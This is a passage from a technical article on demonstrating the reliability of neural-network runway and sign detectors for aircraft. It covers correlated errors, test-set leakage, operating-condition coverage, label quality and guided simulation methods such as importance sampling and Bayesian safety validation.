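| 0.1 | 8.1 × 10⁻³ | 41 times |
| 0.3 | 4.4 × 10⁻² | 220 times |
| 1 | 0.1 | 500 times |

A correlation of just over 0.01 eliminates the margin between the specified rate and the target. A correlation that small would be surprising for successive images of one object.

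Engineers face the same problem when the output is a number, such as a position. Dalla Corte (2026), in *Safety Process for AI-based Application*, a master's thesis written with the helicopter maker Leonardo, converts the chance p of an excessive error on one input into a failure probability per flight hour. If the network receives N inputs an hour and only k excessive errors in a row cause a failure, the result is approximately

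N · pᵏ

With ten inputs a second, a 1% chance of an excessive error and k = 5, this gives 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. If each excessive error instead had a 50% chance of being followed by another, the expected number of sequences of five would be N · p · 0.5⁴, or about 22 per hour, counting overlapping ones. Dalla Corte says the conversion depends on strong assumptions, including independence, and keeps it out of the main method. The thesis also lists dependence between consecutive errors as an uncertainty that needs a correlation analysis.

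The independence assumption can make even the strictest aviation target, 10⁻⁹, look easy to meet. For a network that misses 1% of images, the binomial formula with the same six-out-of-12 rule gives a probability of about 8 × 10⁻¹² of losing a sign. A few hundred independent images without a miss are enough to support a 1% miss rate. A team could then claim to have beaten 10⁻⁹ with those few hundred images, but nearly all the support for the claim would come from the independence assumption. A direct demonstration needs three billion trials.

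### Using the model only to set requirements

Pai knows that the images are correlated. He replies that engineers should use the binomial model only to set the requirements, and must verify them by testing the component on realistic, correlated data. He also argues that random behaviour lies between perfect behaviour and consistent failure, so requirements derived from it are the minimum, and a component that meets them will also meet the safety target.

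The first part of this reply is sound. Pai's requirements include the target itself, at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation. A team that tests this requirement directly on whole encounters with signs can expose the network that always misses 1% of them.

The second part fails when misses are strongly correlated. That same network meets the requirement of 0.1 per image, and the counting rule works as specified, yet the system fails 50 times as often as its target allows. Other patterns are worse. A miss rate of 0.1 means an average of 1.2 misses per sign, and seven misses are enough to lose a sign, so up to 1.2/7 of all signs, or 17%, could be lost without raising the average. To guarantee the target for any pattern of misses, the network could miss at most 7 × 0.0002 / 12 of its images, or about 0.012%, which is roughly a thousand times stricter than 0.124.

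A network can also fail the per-image requirement and still be safe. If it missed exactly every second image, its miss rate would be 0.5, but it would detect every sign six times and never lose a warning. The miss rate per image is useful as a rough design goal, but it can't replace a test of the requirement per taxi operation.

### How many independent images a test set is worth

Correlation also reduces the information in a test set. If a team has the same number of images, m, from each encounter, survey statisticians would estimate the effective sample size as

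total images / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The effective sample size is the number of independent images that would measure the average miss rate as precisely as the correlated images do. With 12 images per sign and a correlation of 0.3 between them, it is the actual number of images divided by 4.3. Pai's 26,393 images would then be equivalent to about 6,100 independent ones, and reaching the required number would take about 113,000 images of some 9,500 signs.

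The team can estimate ρ from its own results by calculating the share of images missed in each encounter and the variance of that share across encounters. If misses were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.1, the variance for 12 images per encounter would be 0.1 × 0.9 / 12, or 0.0075. If the team finds 0.0225, three times as much, then 1 + 11ρ = 3, so ρ is about 0.18 and twelve images of a sign give only as much information about the miss rate as four independent images.

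Recording more frames per encounter soon stops helping, because the images from one encounter are equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent images. If the correlation ρ within a flight were 0.1, the 3,488 runway images from Xwing's nine flights would be equivalent to about 88 independent images. A tenth flight would add about ten more, while a higher frame rate would add almost none.

Treating each sign as independent can still overstate the evidence, because signs at one airport may share a paint scheme and all images from one afternoon share the weather. It is safer to group the data by the largest unit that shares conditions, such as a flight or an airport. The team can then draw whole groups at random, with replacement, and recalculate the miss rate, repeating this many times to see how much the rate varies. This method, the block bootstrap, needs a reasonable number of groups, and two or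 three airports are too few for a reliable margin of error.

Even a correct effective sample size applies only to the average miss rate. In the earlier example, with 1% of signs always missed, ρ is about 0.09. A network that misses 1% of images on half the signs and 19% on the other half has nearly the same correlation and the same average, but its failure probability is 1.4 × 10⁻³ per sign, about a seventh as high. To predict lost warnings, engineers need to know how often the network misses the worst signs, which they cannot determine from ρ alone.

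### Testing whole encounters

The direct solution is to count each encounter as one trial. For the sign detector, an encounter could start when the sign comes within 85 metres and end at the last moment when a warning would still let the pilot stop in time. The team runs the complete chain (image processing, the network and the counting rule) on the recorded sequence and records whether the warning came in time. For a runway detector, each approach is one trial, and the team has to decide beforehand which errors count as a failure, for example a position outside its limits for more than half a second.

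This approach needs no assumption about correlation within an encounter, but the encounters must still be independent of one another and representative of later operation. Fifteen thousand passes by the same forty signs would provide little evidence about other signs.

Supporting a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ lost warnings per encounter with 95% confidence takes about 15,000 encounters without a lost warning, or 23,700 with one. Pai's calculation requires 26,393 independent images, and if independent images must each show a different sign, the image test needs just as much travel around airports. At the 99.9% confidence he uses, a direct test would need about 34,500 encounters, so the image test might save some work, but it would measure errors per image instead of lost warnings per encounter, which is the wrong quantity.

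For Pai's specified network, the binomial distribution gives a failure probability of 5 × 10⁻⁵ per sign. A detector with that true failure probability has a 47% chance of completing 15,000 encounters without losing a warning, so the team should plan a longer test that permits a few failures.

The image results are still useful as an early check on clustering. If misses are independent and occur at a rate of 0.1, about four signs in 1,000 should be missed in five or more of their 12 images. With a correlation of 0.1, the beta model used above gives about 42. A team could see that difference in its first 1,000 encounters, long before it could measure the failure probability. But a count near four would not rule out clustering, because the network may always miss a rare kind of sign that does not appear in those encounters.

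Pai also proposes a "tolerable miss ratio" of 0.187 for each set of 12 images, which is the expected share of misses plus one standard deviation. This would be too severe as a strict limit, because a network with independent misses at the specified rate would still exceed it on 11% of signs, by missing three or more images. It would work better as a check on how often signs exceed the ratio, since a share well above 11% would suggest clustering or a miss rate above the specified one.

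Testing the warning system on 15,000 encounters is a large but feasible programme. Combining images may well make a runway detector much safer too, but it does not reduce the number of approaches needed to demonstrate a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per approach, because each approach counts as one trial however many images it contains.

### Tracking filters

Software that receives a series of positions usually smooths them instead of counting them. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, recommends limiting the network to single images and using conventional algorithms to handle changes over time. One such algorithm, the tracking filter, predicts the next position from the previous ones and the aircraft's motion, then moves that prediction part of the way towards the new measurement.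 The Kalman filter, the best-known example, sets the size of this step based on the expected errors of the prediction and the measurement.

In the usual analysis of such filters, the measurement errors average zero, have a known spread, and are uncorrelated from one image to the next. Cima and colleagues explain why a neural network may not satisfy these conditions. A guarantee on its average error only limits the size of the error, so the network may still consistently place the runway too far to one side. They also distinguish isolated errors, which changing a single pixel might correct, from errors that occur because the training data had few similar images or because the scene is intrinsically difficult. After an error of the second kind, the network is likely to get the next image wrong as well.

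Filters are good at removing isolated errors. For example, a simple filter might move its estimate a fifth of the way towards each new measurement. If the runway position measured from one image is wrong by 10 metres to the side, the estimate shifts by 2 metres, and after five correct measurements less than 0.7 metres of the error remains.

A persistent error passes through the filter. If the network mistakes some other edge for the runway's edge and is 10 metres off for 20 images, the filter's estimate ends up 9.9 metres off. After the network recovers, the estimate stays more than 1 metre off for another ten images, or one second at ten images per second. Many filters also reject measurements that are too far from the prediction, to limit the effect of isolated errors. Once the estimate has settled on the wrong edge, this check may reject the correct positions.

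A filter can also hide missing detections, because it can continue to predict positions for a while without new measurements. This is useful if the network misses the runway for three images. But during a longer gap, the autopilot keeps receiving a plausible position that depends less and less on the camera images. Unless the software also reports the age of the last measurement, the autopilot may receive a wrong position without warning instead of no position.

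The filter will also overestimate its own accuracy if it treats correlated errors as independent. Suppose single positions have a standard error of 3 metres and the software averages 100 of them, after correcting for the aircraft's motion. With independent errors, the standard error of the average would be 0.3 metres. With a correlation of 0.3 between every pair of errors, it is about 1.7 metres, and more images can't reduce it below 1.6. Cima and colleagues mention that engineers could estimate uncertainty by treating successive images as repeated measurements. That estimate must also account for correlation, because a hundred positions with the same error will agree closely.

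They recommend calculating average errors separately for different operating conditions, so that a good overall average does not hide poor performance in some of them. For a runway detector, this could mean separate averages for low sun, wet runways or steep approach angles. A test of whole approaches should then evaluate the filter's position output and record how large each error becomes and how long it lasts.

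## Why a test score may not carry over to operation

The bounds from a held-out test are valid only if the test cases come from the same mix of conditions as later flights and are labeled correctly. More data tightens the bounds but does not make either assumption true. A team can test a runway detector on a million approaches in clear weather and know very little about how it performs in sleet.

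### Conditions missing from the test

Engineers can group the inputs in the failure probability formula into conditions, such as clear daylight, low sun, rain and snow, which gives a weighted sum per approach:

operational failure probability = Σ π(c) · p(c)

Here π(c) is the share of approaches the aircraft will fly in condition c, and p(c) is the detector's failure probability in that condition. A test estimates a similar sum, but with each condition's share of the test set in place of π(c).

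Suppose that 1% of approaches in operation have low sun, that the test set contains no such approaches, and that the detector fails on 10% of them. Low sun then adds 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻³ to the failure probability per approach. A test of 30,000 approaches without a failure seems to support a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, and a test of three billion seems to support 10⁻⁹, but the true probability is at least 10⁻³ in both cases.

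A team that knows nothing about how the detector behaves in low sun has to assume that it always fails there, which adds the full 1% to the estimated failure probability. To support a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ under the same assumption, the team would have to know that all the conditions missing from its test together make up less than one approach in a billion.

Wrong shares are easier to correct, as long as none of them is zero. If low sun makes up 10% of operation and 2% of the test set, each low-sun failure should count five times. Durand and colleagues recommend this kind of reweighting for rare cases, which the team puts into the test set on purpose and then weights by how likely they are in operation. For a test without failures, the bound becomes approximately

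95% upper bound ≈ 3 × the largest value of π(c) / n(c)

where n(c) is the number of test approaches in condition c. A clean test is still just believable, at the 5% level, if the detector should have failed about three times during it. In the worst case, all of that hidden risk sits in the condition with the fewest tests for its share. The table gives the bound for 30,000 clean approaches when low sun makes up 1% of operation.

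| Low-sun approaches among the 30,000 | 95% upper bound per approach |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 60 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10 | 2.6 × 10⁻³ |
| 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻² |

With 60 low-sun approaches, the bound stays at 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ even if the team adds a million approaches in other conditions. It also depends on the team's estimate of each condition's share of approaches. If low sun turns out to make up 3% of approaches instead of the estimated 1%, the bound triples.

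### Images from the same landing

The most common cause of a misleadingly good score is data leakage, where the test set contains information that the network already had in training. A camera that takes six images a second produces about 540 images in a 90-second approach. If a team assigns a random tenth of all images to the test set, about 99% of the test images will have been taken a sixth of a second before or after a training image, so a network can score well mostly by memorising the training images.

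*Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) shows the size of the effect. The report comes from a joint FAA and Daedalean project that collected and labelled about 200,000 real images at 14 airports. One of the system's networks measures the runway's outline, including the threshold, the line where the landing surface begins. The team tested this network on several sets of about 2,000 images each. The last column gives the share of errors that fell within the standard deviation the network reported. That share should be about 68%.

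| Images used for the check | Median threshold error (pixels) | Error exceeded by 5% of images (pixels) | Within the reported standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random images from the training landings | 1.6 | 18.3 | 76% |
| Other landings at Buochs, Switzerland | 1.1 | 31.9 | 80% |
| Other landings in Florida | 1.8 | 12.9 | 63% |
| Other landings at Brno, Czech Republic | 5.8 | 51.6 | 28% |
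| Runways absent from the training data | 17.3 | 312.5 | 27% |

The median error on unseen runways was 11 times the error on random images. The network's estimate of its own uncertainty was also much less reliable on unseen runways, so software that relied on it would have accepted many bad measurements. Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that the network had memorised some aspects of the training runways, and that it needed more training runways, a simpler design or more varied training images.

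These figures come from an example partway through training, and an error in pixels does not necessarily mean that the landing system fails. The figures may also overstate the network's accuracy, because the project measured it on the validation images, which also guide development. The project did not build a separate test set, partly because of the cost.

To prevent leakage, a team splits the data by whole landings, flights, runways or airports. The right unit depends on what will be new in operation, so a detector that will be used at new airports has to be tested on airports held out of training. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) does this with a public set of about 110,000 artificial images of runways at 260 large airports, reserving about half of the airports for testing. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) splits by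 runway, with 6,410 training images from 22 runways and 1,458 validation images from five others.

Holding out whole runways or airports for testing also shows how few independent places a data set contains. If a detector handled all five held-out runways perfectly, the 95% upper bound on the share of runways it can't handle would be 45%. If it handled all 130 held-out airports perfectly, the same bound on the share of airports would be 2.3%, provided the 130 were a random sample of the airports in operation.

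Bougacha and colleagues' detector did well at airports that were not in its training data, with an average precision of 0.967. This score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more runways and makes fewer false detections. They give no matching score for airports in the training data, so the size of any drop is unknown. Average precision also does not translate into a failure probability per approach.

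### The Florida flight tests

In March 2021, Daedalean demonstrated its system in a Cessna in Florida with FAA staff on board. The aircraft made 18 approaches over two flights, some to runways in the training data and some to two parallel runways at Vero Beach that were not in that data.

The system gave good guidance on two of the four approaches to the first Vero Beach runway. On the other two, the parallel runway came into view first, and the system detected several runways without selecting the right one. Its uncertainty was very high, so it gave no guidance. It performed well on all three approaches to the second runway, despite severe sun glare, although on the first it put the aircraft slightly too low and too close because the runway width in its database was wrong.

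Five of the seven approaches on unseen runways were good. If the two without guidance count as failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is 0.66 per approach. All seven approaches took place at one airport. Even 18 approaches without a failure would have lowered the bound only to 0.15.

In a press release on AVweb, *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA* (2022), Daedalean's chief executive said the system had performed well and had spotted, from almost 5 km away, a runway it had not been trained on. He did not mention the two approaches without guidance. His statement is compatible with the full report, since a system can find an unfamiliar runway from far away and still be unable to choose between two side by side.

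The flights also exposed problems that a test on stored landing images would probably have missed. During cruise between airports, the system briefly tracked a river with two bridges as a runway. In sharp turns it lost the real runway for a few seconds, because the onboard computer could run the detector only once every 1.4 seconds.

### Training on every runway served

Xwing, the cargo company, would instead avoid the problem of new airports. Durand and colleagues propose training the detector on every runway where the aircraft is expected to land. For Xwing's airline, this meant 65 airports, plus the alternates where a flight might divert. These runways make up 80% of the development data. The rest comes from other airports, so that the network also learns what runways look like in general.

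Durand and colleagues call this "healthy" overfitting. Overfitting normally means that a network has learned the peculiarities of its training examples and performs worse on new ones as a result. Here, the new examples will be further landings on the same runways, so some of those peculiarities will recur. Daedalean's figures suggest the approach should help. Its network had a median threshold error of 1.1 to 5.8 pixels on new landings at familiar runways, compared with 17.3 pixels on unfamiliar ones.

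This method also narrows the claim a test can support. A test on new landings at the 65 airports is fair evidence about those airports, because later flights will also be new landings at familiar runways. The same test would be leaky evidence about airports in general. At best, the team can claim that the detector fails on no more than one in 10,000 approaches to these runways, as they looked when the team photographed them. If the airline adds a destination, it has to collect images there, retrain the detector and test it again.

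The test also has to measure the detector's performance at each of the 65 airports, not only its average. If all of them are equally busy, a single airport where the detector fails on 1% of approaches adds 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ to the overall failure probability, which is more than the entire allowance of 10⁻⁴. A test of 30,000 approaches would include about 460 at each airport. Xwing's nine test flights, with one approach each, covered at most nine of the airports.

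A subtler risk is that the network learns to recognise the place instead of the runway. If it locates the threshold partly from a nearby hangar, it will score very well until the airport moves the threshold. Balduzzi and colleagues checked for this by sliding a small blurred square across images from three airfields and recording how much the calculated position changed. The network was most sensitive to the runway's corners and edges and to the horizon, and much less to other areas. This is reassuring about their network, but they warn that such checks give no certainty about images outside the data.

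A team that trains on every served runway could also test on some unfamiliar ones, even if the aircraft will never land there. A large gap between the two scores would suggest that the network relies on memory, and the airline could use the size of the gap to judge how careful to be when an airport changes something. With that check, the proposal seems sensible for an airline with fixed routes, but much less so for a private aircraft whose owner might fly anywhere.

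### Keeping test data from the developers

Even a well-chosen test set loses its value if developers use it repeatedly. Durand and colleagues suggest that a certification team set aside some of the data from every collection campaign before the engineers receive the rest. The engineers hand over a finished detector and get back its results. If it fails, the certification team may describe the kind of approach it failed on, but should keep the images out of training.

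The results are still informative. Suppose the engineers submit ten detectors, each with a failure probability exactly at the limit and therefore a 5% chance of passing. If the outcomes are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass. The certification team could allow each detector only a 0.5% chance of passing, which would keep the chance that any of them passes below 5%. For a target failure probability of 10⁻⁴, each detector would then need about 53,000 failure-free approaches instead of about 30,000.

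The correction works if the certification team answers only "pass" or "fail". A description such as "it misses runways in low sun" is more useful to the engineers, and it would be unreasonable to withhold a known safety problem from them. But they may then tune the next detector to the few low-sun flights in that test set. Replacing those flights after each round prevents this but requires more flying.

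The certification team also has to test the version of the network that will fly. Converting it for the aircraft's computer may round its weights and change some of its outputs, so Durand and colleagues calculate the final scores on the converted network.

### Wrong labels

A test compares the detector's output with a label, which can also be wrong. Daedalean's annotators marked each image by hand in about 20 seconds, so 200,000 images took roughly 1,100 hours. The developers then inspected a small random sample of each batch and accepted or rejected the whole batch. An inspector who finds no errors in 300 randomly sampled labels can conclude only, with 95% confidence, that at most 1% of the batch's labels are wrong.

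Random labeling mistakes are the less dangerous kind, because they usually show up as disagreements between the label and the network. When Balduzzi and colleagues examined the images with the largest errors, they found some where the network was right and the annotator was wrong. Rechecking the agreements also matters, because correcting labels only where the detector seems to have failed can only lower the measured failure rate.

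Systematic mistakes are harder to find. If annotators consistently mark the edge of the paved shoulder instead of the edge of the runway, the network will learn the same mistake, and a test with labels from the same annotators will not reveal it. Balduzzi and colleagues recommend comparing labels with an independent source, such as satellite positioning, but that source must be accurate enough. In the Florida tests, they assumed an uncertainty of 10 metres for the GPS positions, so the comparison could not reliably reveal smaller errors.

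Automatic labels have the same weakness. Bougacha and colleagues calculated theirs from a public database of runway corners. The positions in it were typically a few metres off, and further off where an airport had repainted its markings. An error of a few metres made a label unusable for their purposes, so they remeasured the runway ends in each of their five image sources, using a separate network to find the threshold markings.

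### The operational design domain in use

The operational design domain is supposed to specify the mix of conditions. Developers use it to check whether their data are complete, meaning that they include every condition in the domain, and representative, meaning that they include those conditions in the right proportions (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2025, *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*). Contractors working for EASA (2024) reported that completeness and representativeness often go unaddressed and that few tools exist to address them.

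Daedalean's domain included distances of 0.3 to 2 nautical miles from the runway, glide slope angles of 2.5° to 8°, visibility above 4 km and a sun at least 5° above the horizon. To check completeness, Balduzzi and colleagues divided each of three position parameters into ten intervals, which gives 1,000 boxes, and found that about 700 contained at least one image. The empty boxes corresponded to positions that are dangerous to fly, such as a steep approach from far to one side. The team also found gaps for bad weather, desert surroundings and runways wider than 50 metres.

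Counting boxes becomes impractical as the number of parameters grows. Six parameters divided in the same way give a million boxes, and 200,000 images could fill at most a fifth of them. A box also counts as covered if it contains a single image, which provides almost no evidence about the failure rate there. The method is also limited to parameters that somebody thought to list, and the list would probably not include rivers with two bridges.

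To get the proportions right, a team needs measurements of how and where the aircraft fly. Bougacha and colleagues instead drew camera positions uniformly, with ten images per runway in each of three distance bands. That is reasonable for comparing detectors, but real approaches cluster around the normal glide path, so these images overrepresent unusual positions, which then count too heavily in the score. Their image generator also accepts recorded flight paths, such as those from the position reports that aircraft broadcast, which a team could use to estimate an operational failure rate.

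Test data can differ greatly from what a system meets in operation. The earlier version of the data set covered only airports with a single runway, although airports with two or more handle 80% of commercial air traffic. Nobody could have predicted the confusion between parallel runways at Vero Beach from a score on that version.

The edges of the domain need separate attention, because aircraft do not stop exactly at a limit. Bougacha and colleagues defined a margin around theirs, in which some parameter exceeds its normal range but stays within twice the limit. They trained one detector only on runways inside the domain and another on runways in the margin as well, and tested both at unseen airports:

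| Training data | Near-boundary runways found, out of 8,178 | Average precision inside the domain | Average precision including the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the domain only | 4,632 (57%) | 0.967 | 0.908 |
| Inside the domain and margin | 7,808 (95%) | 0.870 | 0.967 |

The 57% reflects more than a loss of ability, because the first detector was never trained to detect the near-boundary runways. The second detector's lower score inside the domain has a similar explanation, since the scoring counts every near-boundary runway it finds as a false detection. Even so, moving the boundary reversed the detectors' ranking without any change to either network. A team therefore has to define the domain before testing and decide what the detector should do just outside it.

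Such data sets most often lack rare weather and lighting conditions. Bougacha and colleagues used only good-weather images, partly because some of their image sources can't produce night scenes or storms. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* also limits its case study to clear daylight. A team can restrict the detector to those conditions, but the aircraft then needs a reliable way to detect when it has left them.

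On seven approaches in Florida around and after sunset, Daedalean's system detected the runway later and later, though always from more than one nautical mile away, according to Balduzzi and colleagues. Their report also includes a comment from the FAA's pilots that, in evening conditions, the system did not detect the runway while they could still see it. On the last landing, when the light was well outside the permitted range, the system did not engage. A limit on operating conditions such as "sun more than 5° above the horizon" is easy to check from the time and the aircraft's position, but it is harder to check for fog patches or a wet runway that reflects the sun.

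Simulated images can fill some of these gaps, and a detector of unfamiliar inputs may catch some of the remaining cases in flight. Daedalean had switched off its detector in Florida because it was unfinished.

### Changes over years of service

Even a test set that matches operation at certification gradually becomes outdated. Airports repaint markings and build new terminals, airlines start flying to colder places, and lenses collect scratches. These changes may not each require retraining, but the old score was measured under conditions that no longer quite match operation.

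A change in how the images look can be enough to harm performance. Bougacha and colleagues created images of the same scenes with five sources, three based mainly on satellite pictures and two on flight simulators. A detector trained only on images from the X-Plane simulator did well on other X-Plane images but poorly on those from the other four sources. The detector trained on all five had the best average score. These sources probably differ more than a new camera and an old one do, but the result is a good reason to include images from worn and dirty cameras in both training and testing. Daedalean avoided part of the problem by collecting its data with the same type of camera that the flight system uses.

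A team can test how well a detector works as conditions change over time by training it on flights up to a certain date and testing it on later ones. This only covers the kinds of change that occurred during the test period. Training on one year's flights and testing on the next year's doesn't show how the detector will perform with a five-year-old lens, so the airline also has to keep checking samples of its output in service.

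Those checks can work for moderate targets. At Xwing's pace of 400 flights a week, a detector with a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per approach would fail about once in 25 weeks. If worn cameras raised the probability to 10⁻³, it would fail every two or three weeks, and the airline could notice within a few months if somebody reviewed every approach. For a target of 10⁻⁹, a tenfold increase would still produce only one failure in about 4,800 years at that pace, so the airline could not detect the increase from its own records.

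## Estimating rare failures with guided simulation

A simulator can produce low sun, steep approaches and unfamiliar runways without anyone having to fly them. Engineers can also concentrate on cases where the detector is likely to fail. If they correct for running those cases more often than they would occur, a few hundred well-chosen images can estimate the failure probability as well as many thousands of random ones. But the estimate applies to the simulator, and turning it into a bound for real flights is much harder.

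### How many random runs an estimate takes

Plain Monte Carlo simulation draws each case at random from the operational distribution, the mix of conditions that engineers expect in service. If the detector fails with probability p, the first failure takes 1/p runs on average. That is 10,000 runs for a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ and a billion for 10⁻⁹.

An estimate based on one failure is very rough. The relative error is about 1/√k, where k is the number of failures seen, so reducing it to 10% takes about 100 failures. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the same rule in terms of runs, with about 10ʳ⁺² runs needed for a 10% error when the failure probability is near 10⁻ʳ.

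Rendering also takes time. Bougacha and colleagues needed 15 to 40 hours on standard hardware for each of their five image sources, a rate of roughly a thousand images an hour. At that rate, one computer would need about six weeks to estimate a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per image to within 10%, and more than 11,000 years to estimate one of 10⁻⁹ with the same precision.

### Importance sampling

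Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by making failures more common in the simulation than in operation, then giving each one less weight. The formula again uses P(x), the probability of case x in operation, and w(x), which is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. If Q(x) is the probability of x in the simulation, then after n runs

estimated failure probability = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) · P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

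Suppose 0.1% of approaches combine low sun with a wet runway, and the detector fails on 20% of these and on no others. Its failure probability is then 2 × 10⁻⁴ per approach. In 1,000 random runs, a team would expect one such approach and would probably see no failures.

The team could instead give half of the 1,000 runs to low sun on a wet runway. About 100 of those 500 runs will fail. The condition is 500 times as common in the simulation as in operation, so each failure counts as 1/500, and the estimate is

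100 × (1/500) / 1,000 = 2 × 10⁻⁴

The relative error is about 9.5%. Random simulation would need about 555,000 runs to do as well.

The ideal Q would produce only failures, in proportion to how often they occur in operation. A single run would then give the exact failure probability, but the team would already have to know that probability to construct this Q. Practical methods start with a guess at Q and improve it as results come in.

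### Why the estimate is not a bound

Now suppose that the detector also fails on one ordinary approach in 10,000, for a reason nobody has thought of. The true failure probability is then 3 × 10⁻⁴, but the 500 ordinary runs have only a 5% chance of including such a failure. In the other 95% of cases, the team still gets an estimate of about 2 × 10⁻⁴ with an apparent error of about 10%, and nothing shows that a third of the risk is missing. When the runs do include the extra failure, it counts about double and the estimate jumps to more than 2 × 10⁻³. The method is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions is correct, but a single estimate will nearly always be too low.

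A 95% upper bound has to allow for failures of this kind. By the 3/n rule, 500 ordinary runs without a failure show only that the failure probability on ordinary approaches is below 6 × 10⁻³. The bound for all approaches is therefore at least 30 times the estimate. A thousand random runs without a failure would have given a bound of 3 × 10⁻³. Guiding the simulation improved the estimate but raised the bound, because the extra runs in low sun left fewer runs for all other conditions.

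*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with a guarantee for a finite number of runs, and notes that inequalities such as Hoeffding's also work for weighted results. Hoeffding's margin grows in proportion to the largest weight a run can have. Here that weight is about 2, and the margin after 1,000 runs is 0.077, nearly 400 times the estimate. Tighter inequalities reduce the margin, but no formula can rule out failures in conditions the team has hardly simulated.

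### Bayesian safety validation

Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, developed a guided method at Stanford University and Xwing and tried it on a runway detector. It treats the detector as a black box, so engineers need only its inputs and outputs. It works as follows:

1. The engineers choose the operating parameters and state how likely each value is. For the runway detector these were the glide slope angle, centred on 3° with a standard deviation of 0.5°, and the distance to the runway, from 0 to 4 nautical miles, with short distances more likely.
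2. The X-Plane flight simulator renders an image for one pair of values, and the detector either finds the runway or misses it.
3. The program fits a surrogate to all the results so far. A surrogate is a fast statistical model that predicts what the detector would do at untried points. This one is a Gaussian process, which assumes that nearby points tend to have similar results. It gives each point a predicted failure probability and an uncertainty, which is larger far from any tested point.
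4. The program picks three new points. The first is where the surrogate is most uncertain. The second is near the boundary between predicted success and predicted failure, where the predicted probability is 0.5. The third is a random draw from the predicted failures, in proportion to their operational likelihood.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4, the program lays a grid of 500 by 500 points over the two parameters and uses the surrogate to mark each point as a success or a failure.

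Operational likelihood also influences the first two choices, but less so in later rounds, so that the search eventually reaches unlikely corners. The final estimate is

Σ P(xᵢ) · ŵ(xᵢ) / Σ P(xᵢ)

where the sums run over the grid and ŵ(xᵢ) is 1 where the surrogate predicts a failure. This differs from ordinary importance sampling in one important way. The weights apply to the surrogate's predictions, so the estimate is unbiased only if those predictions are right. For systems with random outputs, Moss and colleagues weight the actual results instead.

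Bayesian safety validation was tested on three artificial problems with known answers. Random simulation and population Monte Carlo, which adapts its sampling from round to round, each had up to 252,500 runs. Bayesian safety validation settled on a more accurate estimate in under 1,000 runs on all three problems. On one problem, random simulation never produced a usable estimate.

A second comparison kept the surrogate and changed only the method for choosing points. Latin hypercube and Sobol sampling are standard ways of spreading points evenly. The table gives the relative error in the failure probability after 999 runs.

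| Choice of points | One region, far from normal operation | Two square regions | Three rounded regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin hypercube | 45% | 24% | 10% |
| Sobol sequence | 51% | 27% | 0.8% |
| Regular grid | 58% | 26% | 0.3% |
| Uniform random | 26% | 17% | 4.9% |
| Bayesian safety validation | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.1% |

The advantage is large when failures are unlikely and small when they are easy to find. Another test compared the three rules for choosing points, using only 90 runs on the two squares. The boundary rule alone gave an error of 94%, because the search tends to settle on the first failure region it finds. The rule for exploring uncertain areas gave 4.4% on its own, and all three rules together gave 3.6%. Most of the improvement in the estimate therefore came from searching where no failures were known.

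All three problems have two parameters and failure regions with clean edges, which suits a surrogate that predicts similar results for neighbouring points. The failure regions of a neural network may be less regular.

### Xwing's runway detector

Moss and colleagues ran the method on Xwing's detector for 333 rounds, or 999 images. The detector missed the runway in 571 of them. After weighting, the estimated failure probability was 5.8 × 10⁻³, so 999 random images would have contained about six misses. The larger set of misses gives engineers far more information for improving the detector, especially because the method favours misses that are most likely to occur in service.

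Random simulation would also have been practical if only the estimate were needed. Estimating a failure probability of 5.8 × 10⁻³ with a 10% error takes about 17,000 images, which would take less than a day to render at a thousand an hour. This would also have been a quick way to check the surrogate. Guided simulation is much more useful for rarer failures, but these are also harder for the surrogate to find.

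Durand and colleagues then used the method in their worked example, with the same two parameters. They deliberately stopped after 33 rounds, or 99 images, and also report an estimate of 5.8 × 10⁻³. This is 58 times their notional target of 10⁻⁴ per approach, which let them show what a manufacturer could do next. The manufacturer could improve the detector in the regions where it fails, or switch it on only within 2 nautical miles (3.7 km) of the runway. They say the second option would meet the target.

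The restriction makes sense as engineering because a distant runway covers few pixels, which would explain the misses, and distance is easy to check in flight. The claim that the restriction meets the target is much less well supported. Even if all 99 images had been drawn at random from inside 2 nautical miles and the detector had got every one right, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability would be 3%, or 300 times the target. The rest of the support comes from the surrogate. The engineers would also need fresh images to test the limit, because they would be choosing it after seeing the results.

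The units don't match either, because 5.8 × 10⁻³ is a probability per image and the target is per approach. An aircraft on approach passes through every distance, so a detector that can't detect the runway from 3 nautical miles will fail there on every approach. The estimate also counts only missed runways, not false detections.

At the 2023 Computer Vision Summit in San Jose, Durand presented the same method with an estimate of 5%, a target of one failure in 100,000 approaches and a limit of 3 nautical miles. He called the target notional and the estimate an example, so these numbers illustrate the method and are not the measured reliability of Xwing's product.

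### Assumptions that can change the answer

The estimated failure probability can depend as much on the assumed distribution as on the detector. Moss and colleagues gave the distance a spread of 1 nautical mile, and Durand and colleagues gave it 1.5. A detector that misses every runway beyond 2.75 nautical miles and finds every nearer one would have a failure probability of about 0.006 with the first spread and 0.06 with the second. The two papers' identical estimates of 5.8 × 10⁻³ therefore do not confirm each other. Moss and colleagues warn that their result depends largely on the assumed distribution, and recommend taking it from recorded flights.

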